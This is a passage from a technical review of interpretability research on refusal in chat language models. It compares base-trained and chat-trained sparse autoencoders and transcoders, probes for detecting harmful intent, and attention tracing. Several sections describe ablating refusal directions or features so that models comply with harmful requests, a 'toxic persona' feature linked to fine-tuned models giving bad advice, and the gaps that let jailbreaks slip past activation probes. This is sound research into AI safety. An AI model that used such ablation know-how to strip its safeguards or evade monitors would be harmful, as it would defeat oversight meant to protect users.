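In their appendix, Yeo and colleagues measure more directly what the SAEs miss. They continued training the Gemma Scope SAEs for five middle layers on conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, then compared how well the original and retrained versions reconstructed the refusal direction. The cosine similarity with the true direction was 0.86 for the original SAE and 0.98 for the retrained one, whose fidelity they describe as "slightly higher".

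Cosine similarity makes this difference look small. Suppose r is the true refusal direction and r̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of it. Even if r̂ is rescaled by the best possible number s, some of r will be left over:

smallest ‖r − s r̂‖² / ‖r‖² = 1 − cos²

This is the share of the squared length of r that lies outside the direction of r̂. For the two SAEs, it is:

original: 1 − 0.86² = 0.26

retrained: 1 − 0.98² = 0.04

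The original SAE missed 26 per cent of the refusal direction's squared length, and further training on conversations reduced this to 4 per cent. Because the published similarities are rounded, the true reduction could be anywhere from about fivefold to ninefold. The relative error that Kissane and colleagues used for Qwen would be at least as large as these percentages, since it also includes errors in length.

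"Slightly higher" may be a fair description for someone who only wants to find features that affect refusal, since an SAE that reproduces about three-quarters of r probably has plenty of them. It is misleading for research on error nodes, because the missing quarter is the part that needs explaining and retraining removed most of it.

The prediction losses in the appendix have the same problem. When Gemma answered ordinary instructions, replacing its activations with the original SAEs' reconstructions raised the loss by 0.13 to 0.18, depending on the layer. The retrained SAEs raised it by 0.02 to 0.04. The appendix also reports the share of loss recovered, where 0 means the loss is as high as with the activations set to zero and 1 means it doesn't rise. Retraining raised this share only from 0.98 or 0.99 to 1.00, because setting a layer's activations to zero damages the model so badly that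 even a mediocre SAE scores close to 1.

In all five layers, Gemma predicted the text of harmful prompts better with the original SAEs' reconstructions than with its own activations. A lower loss on this text is therefore not a reliable sign that an SAE reconstructs the activations more accurately.

### Why Gemma's gap was smaller than Qwen's

The gap between web text and chats should be larger in Gemma than in Qwen1.5 0.5B. Gemma's original SAE was trained on the base model, probably without the chat template, whereas Qwen's Pile SAE was trained on the chat model with its template.

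Dictionary size is a possible reason. Gemma's SAEs had about twice as many features as Qwen's, so by the rule from the Sonnet SAEs they should have features for concepts about half as frequent. Gemma Scope also uses the newer JumpReLU design and may have had more varied training text. Gemma-2-2B is also several times larger than Qwen1.5 0.5B and may represent harmful requests through concepts that are more common in web text. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time.

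It is also unclear what the retrained SAE learned, because the conversations introduced the chat template, a new kind of text and, apparently, the chat model's activations all at once. The researchers measure the refusal direction on template tokens, so some of the improvement may come from reconstructing those tokens better in general, if their error had varied with the request. Training an SAE on web text with the template, as Kissane and colleagues did, would help isolate the template's effect in Gemma.

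### Feature drift

*Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument from refusal to fine-tuning in general. It proposes that fine-tuning mostly changes when and how strongly existing features activate, which it calls feature drift, rather than creating new features.

They trained SAEs on six base models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, using 2 billion tokens of web text for each SAE. The unexplained variance rose by about 5 per cent when they switched the text from web pages to conversations, and by another 2 to 3 per cent when they also switched from the base model to the chat model. As in Qwen1.5, the text mattered more than the model. Overall, the base-model SAEs did about 9 per cent worse than SAEs trained on the chat model and conversations.

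Galichin and colleagues consider this a small loss. These figures seem to be percentage points of variance, and if so, the loss may not be small relative to the existing error. If an SAE normally leaves 20 per cent of the variance unexplained, an extra 8 points would make its error 40 per cent larger. Qwen2.5 was an exception, with little loss in any setting, which they attribute to the large amount of conversation in its base models' training data. If that is right, Qwen2.5 is a poor test of whether web text is enough.

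The paper's evidence for drift comes from running each base model and its chat version on the same web text. The researchers selected tokens on which the two models' activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9, which were 13 to 17 per cent of tokens depending on the layer. They calculated two ratios for these tokens:

explained ratio = error of SAE on chat activation / difference between chat and base activations

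intersection ratio = number of features active in both models / number active in either

The explained ratio, which compares two mean squared errors, was between 0.3 and 0.7, so the SAE's reconstruction was closer to the chat model's activation than the base model's activation was. The intersection ratio was between 0.1 and 0.5. Each activation had 100 active features, so the two models shared between 18 and 67 of them on these tokens. Galichin and colleagues conclude that the SAE represents what changed with different features that it already had.

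The SAE's error was 30 to 70 per cent as large as the whole change between the models, so it could still include a new concept. The researchers also selected tokens on which the change was large, which makes a low ratio of error to change easier to obtain. A useful comparison would be two activations from the same base model that differ by as much as the two models' activations do. If the SAE also switched to different features between those, a low intersection ratio would be weak evidence of anything specific to chat training.

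### Rebuilding refusal from drifted features

Galichin and colleagues also did a case study of refusal in Gemma-2-2B. Using an SAE trained on the base model, they looked for features that were more active on harmful instructions than on harmless ones, separately in the base and chat models. They then combined the decoder vectors of the top features, using only positive weights, to approximate the chat model's refusal direction as closely as possible.

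| Features used | Cosine similarity, features chosen in the chat model | Cosine similarity, features chosen in the base model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 8 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| 64 | 0.51 | 0.34 |

Only 5 of the top 64 features for distinguishing harmful requests were the same in both models. The chat model's top features already exist in the base model's dictionary, but most of them are not among the base model's top features. This fits with drift. However, the chat model received its template, while the base model received only a line break after the instruction, so some of the difference may come from the format.

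Even with 64 features, 74 per cent of the refusal direction's squared length was missing. Yeo and colleagues, who also studied Gemma-2-2B, found that the original SAE missed only 26 per cent. The two teams used different SAEs, but the main reason for the gap is probably that a full reconstruction uses every active feature, while this one used 64 features chosen for being more active on harmful instructions. It excluded features that are active on harmless requests but not on harmful ones, and these features also contribute to the difference between the means.

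The results suggest that the dictionary contains much of the refusal direction but spread over many features, as in Qwen's Pile SAE.

The incomplete reconstruction was still enough to control Gemma's behaviour. On 100 harmful requests, removing the direction built from 64 chat-model features reduced the share of safe answers from 100 to about 10 per cent, matching the effect of removing the true refusal direction. Removing a direction built from the base model's top 64 features reduced it only to about 70 per cent. Adding the chat-model direction on harmless requests produced a refusal about half the time, while adding the base-model direction almost never did.

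The first result is surprising because removing a vector with a cosine similarity of 0.51 to r takes away only about a quarter (0.51²) of any activation that lies along r. But Galichin and colleagues removed the vector throughout the model, so they may also have damaged earlier steps that build up r. The features are therefore relevant to refusal, but their effect on behaviour is a poor measure of how much of the refusal direction they contain.

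### New features or new uses for old ones

OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* provides another example of reuse. The researchers trained their SAE on GPT-4o's base model because they expected the important concepts to form during pretraining. They then applied it to chat versions of GPT-4o, including some that they had fine-tuned to give bad advice. This fine-tuning had made those models behave badly in general. One feature, which the researchers call the toxic persona, was particularly effective at causing this behaviour when they strengthened it and at reducing it when they weakened it.

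In pretraining text, the toxic persona feature is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. In conversations, it is most active on jailbreak prompts, the answers they produce, and passages that users have flagged as offensive. It responds especially to jailbreaks that ask the model to play a character without the usual restrictions. The feature's highest activation on each prompt was enough to separate these jailbreaks from ordinary instructions with an AUROC of 0.96, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, and from other kinds of jailbreak with an AUROC of 0.93.

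The dictionary learned a feature for villains from web text, and that feature was useful for understanding one type of jailbreak. But the study concerns harmful behaviour rather than refusal. It also doesn't report comparable results for an SAE trained on conversations, which might have had better features for the same prompts.

Other researchers look for concepts that are new after chat training. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) use crosscoders, which learn one dictionary for a base model and its chat version together, to see which concepts shift and which emerge. Galichin and colleagues acknowledge that such work has found features specific to fine-tuned models, such as ones for apologies and tool use, and that SAEs trained on the difference between the two models' activations have isolated refusal features.

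The disagreement may partly be about what counts as a feature. Qwen's chat SAE had a single feature where its Pile SAE used dozens, so the same change in a model could look like a new feature in one dictionary and drift in another.

### Features that can trigger a refusal

Another way to find the features behind a refusal is to work backwards from the refusal direction. Lee, Breck and Arditi (2025) did this for the chat version of Gemma-2-2B in a preliminary study, *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*. They calculated how a small change in an early layer would affect the strength of the refusal direction in a later one, then looked for Gemma Scope features whose decoder vectors pointed towards a stronger refusal.

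The researchers tested three harmless requests written to be close to the border of refusal. For a request about how to hug someone, the top feature was about sexual content. The top features included infectious disease for a request about a laboratory experiment with bacteria, and scams for a request about getting a client to pay. Gemma normally answered all three, but when the researchers added one of these features, it refused and gave a matching reason. With the scam feature, for instance, it said that it would not explain how to scam people.

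This method avoids the gap that error nodes leave in an attribution graph, because the gradient runs through Gemma's original MLPs rather than through transcoders. The early features it found represent concepts one would expect in web text, and Gemma does refuse when they are strong enough. But they are only candidates for explaining a particular refusal, because Gemma had not refused any of the three requests and the method selects features by what they would do if they were more active, whether or not they are active on the prompt. Lee and colleagues suspect that the method would work less well on prompts that Gemma already refuses, because strengthening the refusal direction might then have little further effect.

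Kim, Jin and colleagues (2026) found in *CRaFT* that features chosen from transcoder graphs also affect refusal in Gemma-3-1B-it. However, their transcoder was matched to the chat model, so the result doesn't test whether a base model's dictionary is enough.

### Refusals that survive the removal of features

In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025) studied 861 harmful requests using the same two chat models as Yeo and colleagues, again with SAEs for the base models. For each request, they searched for a set of features whose removal made the model comply. They found one for 70 per cent of the requests with Llama and 33 per cent with Gemma. Removing the same number of randomly chosen active features never made Llama comply, and made Gemma comply with only 5 requests.

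Many of the features they found were not active on these requests. When the researchers removed only the active features, rather than all of them, the number of successes fell to 372 in Llama and 103 in Gemma. They attribute this to redundancy, in which some features become active only after others are removed and then help preserve the refusal. If so, a graph of the normal computation would omit these features however good the dictionary was, because they play no part in that computation.

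However, 74 per cent of the reserve features in Llama became active on special tokens after the removal, nearly all of them on the marker that begins every text. That marker comes before the request, and a language model's attention only runs backwards, so activations there cannot contain any information about it. Kissane and colleagues also found that the marker is one of the places where SAEs fail to transfer. The reserve features active there may be a side effect of the intervention rather than a second way of detecting harm.

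The labels are a further problem, since many features that mattered for refusal had labels about programming or punctuation. Prakash and colleagues also sorted features by type of harm, based on the requests that activated them, and asked three people to sort a sample using the labels and example texts. The two methods agreed in only about 13 per cent of cases. A dictionary could therefore contain most of the features involved in a refusal without helping a person understand it.

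When Prakash and colleagues removed features, they left the SAE's error unchanged. Gemma still refused about two-thirds of the requests, and Llama about 30 per cent. This could be partly because the error carried information that led to refusal. But the researchers searched only features close to the refusal direction and capped the number they would try, so they may have missed other features that mattered.

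### Why control is not the same as coverage

All these experiments find features that change a model's behaviour. That is evidence that the features are involved in refusal, but it doesn't show how much of the computation they account for. Suppose a refusal feature receives a total input of 10, with 4 from named features and 6 from error, and the model refuses only if the total is at least 8. Removing the named features lowers the total to 6, and removing the error instead lowers it to 4, so either change makes the model comply. A researcher who removed the named features could correctly report that they are necessary for the refusal, even though the error contributes more.

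Steering a model by adding a feature is even less informative about shares. A strong enough feature can push the total above 8 whatever the model normally relies on. Several of these studies compare the effect with that of random features, which rules out that any large change would work but doesn't show how much of the original input came from error. None of the refusal studies reports that share for its refusal features.

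The argument is also weaker for transcoders than for SAEs. Suppose a base model has a feature for harmful subjects and another for caution, and chat training changes an MLP so that the first activates the second. An SAE for the base model could describe the chat model's activations well, because both features are in its dictionary. A transcoder for the base model might have both features too, but it learned to imitate an MLP that did not connect them. When a researcher uses it to trace the chat model, whatever the new connection adds to the MLP's output goes into the error node. The mismatch suspected in Zenity's Gemma graph could cause error this way even if the dictionary contained every relevant feature.

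## The case that chat data alone will not close the gap

Some of what dictionaries miss may be due to their design rather than their training data. A dictionary must represent each activation with a few features, and training rewards low average error, whether or not the features match the concepts a researcher wants. Attribution graphs add another limit by treating attention as fixed. Adding conversations to the training text changes none of this. If these limits matter for refusal, a dictionary trained on plenty of chats should still miss part of what the model represents about harmful requests. Google DeepMind has published an experiment that comes close to testing this prediction.

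### Detecting harmful intent in Gemma

In research notes from March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked whether SAEs help with a practical task, detecting harmful user requests from the activations of Gemma 2 9B's chat version. They labeled prompts by the request rather than Gemma's answer, so a harmful request still counted as harmful if it contained a jailbreak that worked.

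The usual tool for this is a linear probe, a simple classifier that gives each activation x a score:

score = w · x + b

Training on labelled examples sets the weights w and the constant b. A sparse probe has the same form, but it uses only the activations of k SAE features instead of the thousands of numbers in x. If an SAE has a good feature for harmful intent, k = 1 should be enough.

Smith and colleagues trained the probes on about 4,000 prompts, some of them deliberately hard to classify. These included harmful requests disguised with jailbreak text, and harmless prompts that quoted a harmful request but only asked Gemma to do something innocent with it, such as count its words. The final test used 3,850 prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks and innocent tasks that were not in the training data.

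The linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training prompts and 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. The best single SAE feature could not separate the training prompts properly. A probe with about 20 features could, but it did noticeably worse on the unfamiliar prompts. Smith and colleagues had expected the reverse, because a probe with few features has less opportunity to learn accidental patterns in its training data.

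The comparison was slightly unfair to the SAEs, because the linear probe also benefited from data that had been cleaned using SAE features. By looking at which features separated the two classes, the researchers noticed that only their harmless examples contained questions, which a probe could have used as a shortcut. They removed differences like this before the comparison. Even so, a simple classifier could detect harmful intent from Gemma's activations, and the SAEs did not capture it in a few features.

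### What further training on chats changed

The first comparison used SAEs from Gemma Scope, which Google had trained on the chat model's activations over pretraining text formatted as user messages, much like Qwen's Pile SAE. Smith and colleagues suspected that the lack of real conversations was the problem, so they trained new SAEs on chats and also continued training the old ones on them. Both approaches helped about equally. Smith and colleagues estimate that chat training closed "about half the gap" between probes that use SAE features and the linear probe.

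They also trained a linear probe on the SAE's whole reconstruction to measure how much of the useful information survives in all the features together. The table shows how much worse this probe did than one trained on the original activations.

| SAE | Training prompts | Similar new prompts | Unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.00087 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Further trained on chats | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

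On unfamiliar prompts, chat training reduced the loss by only about a fifth. If the losses are differences in AUROC, as the other results are, the probe on the original SAE's reconstruction ranked a harmless prompt above a harmful one in about 5 per cent of pairs, and chat training lowered this to about 4 per cent. The linear probe on the raw activations did so in about 0.1 per cent of pairs.

Chat training can close half the gap on one test and recover only a fifth of the loss on the other because the tests measure different things. It seems to have gathered scattered information about harmful intent into fewer features, but to have recovered only a little of what the reconstruction was missing, and that missing part would appear as error in a graph. The difference between 0.048 and 0.039 may also be partly noise, since SAEs vary from one training run to another.

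This seems to contradict the result for Gemma-2-2B in the previous section, where further training on conversations recovered most of the missing refusal direction. But that direction is a difference between two averages, so errors that vary from prompt to prompt mostly cancel out. They don't cancel for a probe, which has to classify each prompt separately:

w · x = w · SAE(x) + w · e

Here e is the SAE's error on one prompt. Even if e has the same average on harmful and harmless requests, it can be large enough on one jailbreak to change that prompt's score. The refusal direction also came from plain instructions, whereas the probes were tested on requests disguised in unfamiliar ways. An attribution graph also covers one prompt at a time, so the probe result may be the better guide to its error nodes.

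A probe trained from scratch on the reconstruction may score poorly because it learned a direction that works for the training prompts but generalises badly. A poor score therefore doesn't prove that the missing information is in the error. Applying the original probe's w to the reconstruction without retraining would help distinguish between these two explanations.

### Adding the very prompts that were missing

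Smith and colleagues tested whether harmful requests are too rare in the training text by adding the prompts used to train their probes to the chat data, repeated different numbers of times. They also reset some of the SAE's features before further training, in case every feature already represented an older concept. Neither change made a significant difference to how the probes performed on unfamiliar prompts.

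This is the best evidence so far against the view that rarity explains everything. It is not conclusive, because the researchers suspect that their tests were too noisy to detect small improvements. The added prompts also used different jailbreaks from the final test, so an SAE could have learned a feature for the jailbreaks it saw that was of little use for the others. Still, the result is discouraging for anyone hoping to close the gap by adding known jailbreaks to the training text, since a new one will usually look different.

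Smith and colleagues suggest several reasons for the SAEs' poor results. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts in the model, in which case even a perfect SAE would need many features to represent it. The SAE may have learned the relevant concepts badly or missed some of them. Its features may also capture misleading patterns as well as they capture the real signal, so that training a sparse probe would not favor the signal. They guess that several of these explanations are true at once.

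If the transcoder is missing a concept, some of the computation would end up in the error nodes, and better training could in principle fix that. If harmful intent is instead a mixture of many small considerations, a graph might have hardly any error and still give no short explanation of a refusal. The team also doubts that transcoders will transform interpretability, but its experiment used only SAEs, so this is a general judgement.

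### Features that exist but are hard to find

A researcher can also overlook a feature that the dictionary does contain. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (Heindrich, Torr and colleagues, 2025) examines how a chat version of Gemma 2 represents whether it can answer a question. That judgement resembles recognising a harmful request, because both concern a whole prompt and rely on evidence that varies by subject.

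They searched for useful features with 2,000 questions from SQuAD, a public set in which some questions have no answer in the accompanying passage. On other SQuAD questions, the best single features were right about 80 per cent of the time and linear probes about 90 per cent. They then tested both on other kinds of question. Several features worked well on equations, some of which contained an unknown variable. A few also worked on questions about the age of a named person, either a celebrity or someone unknown, but the features did badly on yes/no questions. The linear probes also varied across question types and did poorly on the celebrity questions.

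On an earlier layer, the SAE did have good features for the yes/no questions, equations and celebrities, but the search on SQuAD had found different ones. Combining several features from that search improved the results on SQuAD, but on the other questions the combinations did no better than the best single feature. Heindrich and colleagues blame the SAE's training objective and feature splitting, in which a dictionary divides one concept among several narrower features.

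Something similar could happen in a graph of a jailbreak. A researcher who has identified harmful-request features from plain requests may not recognise a different feature that plays the same role for disguised requests. The graph would then seem to lack a cause for the refusal, although it contains the feature under an unhelpful label.

The answerability study does not test whether chat data would help, because its SAEs also came from Gemma Scope and were trained on pretraining text. The uneven results of the linear probes suggest that the task itself is part of the difficulty. Gemma may have no single representation of answerability for any method to find.

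### Why refusal features helped another probe

Yeo and colleagues, whose refusal features for Gemma and Llama appeared in the previous section, reported what looks like the opposite result. They trained one probe on all of a model's activations and another on only the 7 or 10 refusal features. They trained both on plain harmful and harmless requests, then tested them on plain and disguised harmful requests. The table shows the share of requests each probe classified correctly.

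| Model | Probe trained on | Plain harmful requests | Successful jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | All activations | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Refusal features | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | All activations | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Refusal features | 0.83 | 0.66 |

The refusal features look much better, but the last column has an unusual definition of a correct answer. Yeo and colleagues used only jailbreaks that had worked and labelled them "harmless", so their probe had to predict whether the model would refuse. In Google DeepMind's experiment, the same prompts would have been labelled "harmful".

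With that label, the scores in the last column reverse. Llama's probe on all activations would be right about 97 per cent of the time, and its probe on refusal features only 34 per cent. For Gemma the figures would be 48 and 15 per cent. So the two studies don't conflict, at least for Llama, because its activations still contained strong evidence that the disguised requests were harmful, while its refusal features tracked whether it would refuse.

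The result also depends on the baseline. The model probably refused nearly every harmful request in the training data, so the probe on all activations could have learned to detect either harm or refusal. The refusal features had already been selected by a search for features that affect refusal. A fairer baseline would be a single number, the strength of the activation along the refusal direction. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* compared SAE features with ordinary probes on many classification tasks. SAEs did better on some datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods brought no consistent gain. *Takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* adds that promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared once the researchers had found a strong baseline.

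### What frozen attention hides

Smith and colleagues found that a probe did about as well on the single token that closes the user's message as on the whole prompt. Gemma had already gathered the evidence of harmful intent at that token. Only attention can move information between tokens, so this step depends on attention heads, the separate units in each attention layer that determine which earlier tokens are read. A transcoder processes one token at a time, so it cannot represent how the heads select tokens, whatever text it was trained on.

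Roughly, how much a head at token t reads from an earlier token s depends on a score:

score(t, s) = x_tᵀ W x_s

where x_t and x_s are the two activations and W is a matrix fixed by training. The head converts its scores for all earlier tokens into attention weights that sum to 1. In an attribution graph, a feature at token s then affects a feature at token t through that head by

(activation of the earlier feature) × (attention weight from t to s) × (fixed weight)

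The graph treats the attention weight as a constant.

Suppose a feature for a dangerous word has an activation of 10 and connects to a harmful-request feature through an attention head, with a fixed weight of 1. On a plain request, the head's attention weight on the word is 0.4, so the word's feature adds 4 to the harmful-request feature. A jailbreak surrounds the same word with text that draws attention away, and the attention weight falls to 0.1. The word's feature now adds only 1, and the model may no longer refuse. A graph of the jailbreak would show the weaker connection but no arrow from the distracting text to the harmful-request feature, even though that text caused the change.

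Even with a perfect transcoder, the graphs would not show how the model set its attention. Every error node would be zero, and the replacement and completeness scores would both be 1. Both scores take attention as given, so they don't measure this loss. Ameisen and colleagues therefore discuss it separately from transcoder error. They found many prompts on which the missing attention made their graphs "essentially useless", and chose their case studies to avoid the problem.

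Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) have since started to trace attention too, in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. They write each activation in the attention score as a sum of SAE features, a constant and an error. Multiplying out the score gives one term for each pair of features, and the largest terms suggest why the head attended where it did. On the multiple-choice question about the Second World War, some heads attended to the right option because a "correct answer" feature was active there. When the researchers moved this feature to a wrong option, Haiku's answer changed.

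The method is still affected by the dictionary's errors. Some terms in the score involve the error at one token or the other, and when Kamath and colleagues tried to trace what had activated the "correct answer" features, error nodes hid the inputs from other tokens. They had also tried replacing the attention layers with trained features, but the errors accumulated until error nodes dominated the graphs. They used SAEs instead, which make the steps through the MLPs nonlinear again and so lose one of the main advantages of transcoders. None of their examples is a harmful request. The closest published case is a later Anthropic experiment in which a statement of harmful intent disrupted Haiku's attention to the right answer.

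*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* looks for the small part of each activation that causes a head to attend to a particular token, without using a dictionary or a replacement model. This could show which part of a jailbreak redirects attention, but a researcher would still have to work out what that part represents.

Ameisen and colleagues point out that their graphs include only active features and so don't show what kept other features inactive. If a jailbreak works by switching off a refusal feature, that feature will be missing from the graph of the compliant answer. Researchers can add it by hand, but first they have to guess which of millions of inactive features matters.

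### More than one refusal direction

The SAE experiments on Qwen and Gemma measured how well a dictionary rebuilds a single refusal direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that testing one direction is enough. The paper calculates 11 refusal directions for each of three chat models with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters. Some come from harmful requests, such as those for hate speech or help with crime. Others come from requests that a model should decline because, for example, it lacks a necessary ability or the user has left out essential information.

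In Gemma-2-9B, most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, and a few were close to perpendicular. A dictionary that preserved one of these directions perfectly and nothing else would typically lose 64 to 84 per cent of another's squared length, by the formula from the previous section. Ten of the 11 directions were computed against the same harmless prompts, which should make them more alike, so the differences come from the requests the model should decline. The directions for safety refusals resembled one another more than they resembled the rest.

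Adding any of the 11 directions made the models refuse more, with a similar rise in refusals of harmless requests. The choice of direction mostly affected the style of the refusal. For example, one produced short expressions of confusion and another produced legal or professional disclaimers. Removing a direction gave less uniform results. In Gemma, no single direction stopped more than about 14 per cent of the refusals in a mixed test, whereas a direction calculated from all the categories together stopped 81 per cent. The exact figures need some caution, because Joad and colleagues also write that removing the main safety direction made safety refusals collapse, which is hard to reconcile with the 2 per cent that their table gives for that direction in Gemma.

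They then rebuilt the directions from SAE features. They ranked features by how much more often each was active on refused requests than on answered ones, kept the top features, and compared their combined contribution on each prompt with the true direction. The average similarity was 0.97 for requests that treat the model as a person and 0.85 for incomplete requests. Allowing for the variation between prompts, this leaves about 6 and 26 per cent of the squared length unexplained. Some of that remainder comes from the features they dropped rather than from SAE error. But the unexplained share can evidently differ by a factor of about four depending on which kind of refusal a researcher measures.

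The features overlap more than the directions do. A small core of features was active across many kinds of refusal, while many others were active only for particular subjects or styles. This could explain how one direction can control refusal so well and still describe it poorly. Joad and colleagues cite related work by Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), who found that several independent directions can each control refusal and together form a "concept cone". They also cite Zhang and Sun (2026), who separate a direction for detecting harm from one for carrying out the refusal.

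A refusal direction may also encode a good deal about tone. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) used an SAE with 32,768 features, trained on general text, to decompose a small model's refusal direction. The main features represented things such as hedging, official language, politeness and apology. Only one feature, which produces the usual first word of a refusal, carried the direction's effect on behaviour. The study ranked features partly by comparing refusals with wrong answers, so the mixture might be different for harmful requests. But if a refusal direction mostly encodes tone, an SAE could reconstruct most of it by representing apologies well and still have no feature for what made the request harmful.

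The position of the measurement has the same drawback. Joad and colleagues' SAE analysis covers only the token just before the answer, when the refusal is more or less settled, and leaves earlier tokens to future work. In the spelled-out request to Haiku, the graph failed earlier, on the path into the harmful-request features. A dictionary could reconstruct all 11 directions well at the later token and still have this gap.

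### Wider dictionaries

Adding features to a dictionary should reduce its error without any change in the training text. Ameisen and colleagues found that larger transcoders did improve the replacement and completeness scores, but with diminishing returns. The features also became less general as the transcoder grew. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku continues with the word "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them, but each candidate was active on only some.

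A general harmful-request feature could split in the same way, into separate features for requests about weapons, fraud and so on. Splitting would not necessarily increase the error, but it would make it harder to see what different refusals have in common. Some general features remained in the largest Haiku transcoder, where several dozen features were influential across many refusals, although that is a lot of features for one concept.

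Splitting can also stop a general feature from activating on some of the cases it would otherwise cover. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a feature for American cities except New York and Los Angeles, which have their own features. By analogy, a harmful-request feature might fail to activate on a request about bombs because a narrower feature covers it, and a reader of the graph could wrongly conclude that the model had not detected that the request was harmful.

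Ameisen and colleagues also found that, when they perturbed activations, local replacement models with larger transcoders matched the size of the effects in the original model less closely. They suspect that the frozen normalisation is responsible. Smaller transcoders have broader features but capture less of the computation.

Experiments on harmful requests that vary only the dictionary width are hard to find. Heindrich and colleagues got uneven results on answerability even with the widest SAEs available for their model, which had about 131,000 features, but they did not compare these with narrower SAEs. The rule from the Sonnet SAEs predicts that a wider dictionary will have features for rarer kinds of harmful request, but not whether any of those features will be active on a disguise that was absent from the dictionary's training data.

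## Transcoders and dictionaries adapted to chat data

Attribution graphs use transcoders, but researchers have compared web text with conversations as training data mainly for SAEs, and comparable figures for transcoders are hard to find. Even for SAEs, the benefit of conversations depends on the test. Further training on chats cut the missing share of Gemma-2-2B's refusal direction from 26 to 4 per cent, but in Gemma 2 9B it recovered only about a fifth of what a probe for harmful intent had lost. Transcoders for chat models are now public, and researchers have developed several ways to adapt an existing dictionary to new text or a new model.

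### What carries over from SAEs

The frequency argument should apply to both kinds of dictionary, but the measurements of the refusal direction don't carry over so easily. At the last template token before the answer, every prompt has the same token and therefore the same embedding. Any difference between harmful and harmless requests must come from what the layers have added since. If Δ stands for the mean on harmful instructions minus the mean on harmless ones, the refusal direction after layer ℓ is

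r = ΔAttention(1) + ΔMLP(1) + … + ΔAttention(ℓ) + ΔMLP(ℓ)

An SAE at layer ℓ only has to reproduce the total. Transcoders have to reproduce every MLP term, and at this token they miss

Δe(1) + … + Δe(ℓ)

where e(k) is the error at layer k. An SAE could reproduce nearly all of r even if the transcoders in the earlier layers missed half of each MLP term. The transcoders could also look good simply because attention had supplied most of r. That would not make the graph complete, since attention copies information from earlier tokens, and the MLPs at those tokens may have written it in ways their transcoders missed.

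When a researcher traces a chat model with a base model's transcoder TC, the error has two parts:

e = [MLP_base(x) − TC(x)] + [MLP_chat(x) − MLP_base(x)]

The left bracket is the transcoder's error in copying the base model's MLP. Better training text could reduce this error. The right bracket is the change that chat training made to the MLP, which would remain even if the transcoder copied the base MLP perfectly. Kissane and colleagues found that the choice of training text mattered more than the choice of model for SAEs on Qwen, but this may not be true for transcoders.

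### Gemma Scope 2

The most direct solution is to train transcoders on the chat model itself, using conversations. Google DeepMind did this for Gemma Scope 2, a collection of dictionaries released in December 2025 for the Gemma 3 models (270 million to 27 billion parameters). *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes SAEs and transcoders for every layer, with a separate version of each for the chat model.

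The chat versions started from the base model's dictionaries and were trained further on conversations. The user prompts came from two public collections, LMSYS-Chat-1M and OpenAssistant. The Gemma models themselves, rather than other models, wrote the answers, which presumably included refusals. These transcoders should avoid both mismatches that probably affected Zenity's Gemma graph.

Many of the transcoders also have an extra term, called a skip connection:

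TC(x) = W_dec f(W_enc x + b_enc) + b_dec + W_skip x

The matrix W_skip handles the nearly linear part of the MLP's computation, so the features only need to capture the rest. McDougall and colleagues found that it improved reconstruction. In a graph, it should also replace some of the error with edges between earlier and later nodes. But these edges need no new features, so a higher replacement score would not necessarily mean that the transcoder had learned to represent harmful requests.

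According to Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the training also used a version of the Matryoshka method, which encourages the first features in a dictionary to give a reasonable reconstruction without the others. This might help a general harmful-request feature stay active on requests that a narrower feature also covers.

No one has published measurements of any of this on refusals. McDougall and colleagues evaluated the dictionaries on pretraining text unless they say otherwise, and they give no reconstruction figures for chats. They compare graphs on a single prompt, in which Gemma-3-1B-it has to complete the abbreviation of an organisation's name. They count how many features account for a given share of the influence, but give no replacement or completeness scores. Google DeepMind (2025) presented the chat dictionaries as tools for studying jailbreaks and refusal mechanisms.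 The technical paper also mentions jailbreaks as a behaviour that cross-layer methods could help explain, but it contains no graph of a refusal and therefore no error share for one.

The paper also does not report how many tokens of conversation the adaptation took or how much worse the chat versions became on web text. Computing power is a further constraint for graphs. The transcoders have about 16,000 or 262,000 features per layer, and Google DeepMind suggests that researchers may want the narrower ones for larger models. By the rule from the Sonnet SAEs, a concept would need to appear on about 1 token in 16,000 to have an even chance of a feature in the narrower transcoders. If the concept appears on one token of a 400-token conversation, it would need to appear in about one conversation in 40, compared with one in 650 for the wider transcoders. Harmful requests in general might be that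 common in real chats, but a particular way of disguising them almost certainly isn't.

Ten months after the release, some researchers were still tracing substitute models. In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) studied how chat models respond to people who disclose suicidal thoughts, and why the models sometimes refuse to engage. They write that the models in their main experiments lacked either open weights or compatible transcoders, so they built graphs for three smaller ones. One of these, Qwen2.5-1.5B, had no transcoders either, so they traced its answers using Qwen3-1.7B. The resulting graphs show how Qwen3-1.7B would process the same words. Their main experiments did include the chat version of Gemma 3 27B, which Gemma Scope 2 covers, so the obstacle there may have been software or the computing power required.

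### Transcoder adapters

Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, propose a dictionary for only the part of an MLP that fine-tuning has changed. Their adapter T runs alongside the base model's MLP and learns to make up the difference:

MLP_base(x) + T(x) ≈ MLP_fine-tuned(x)

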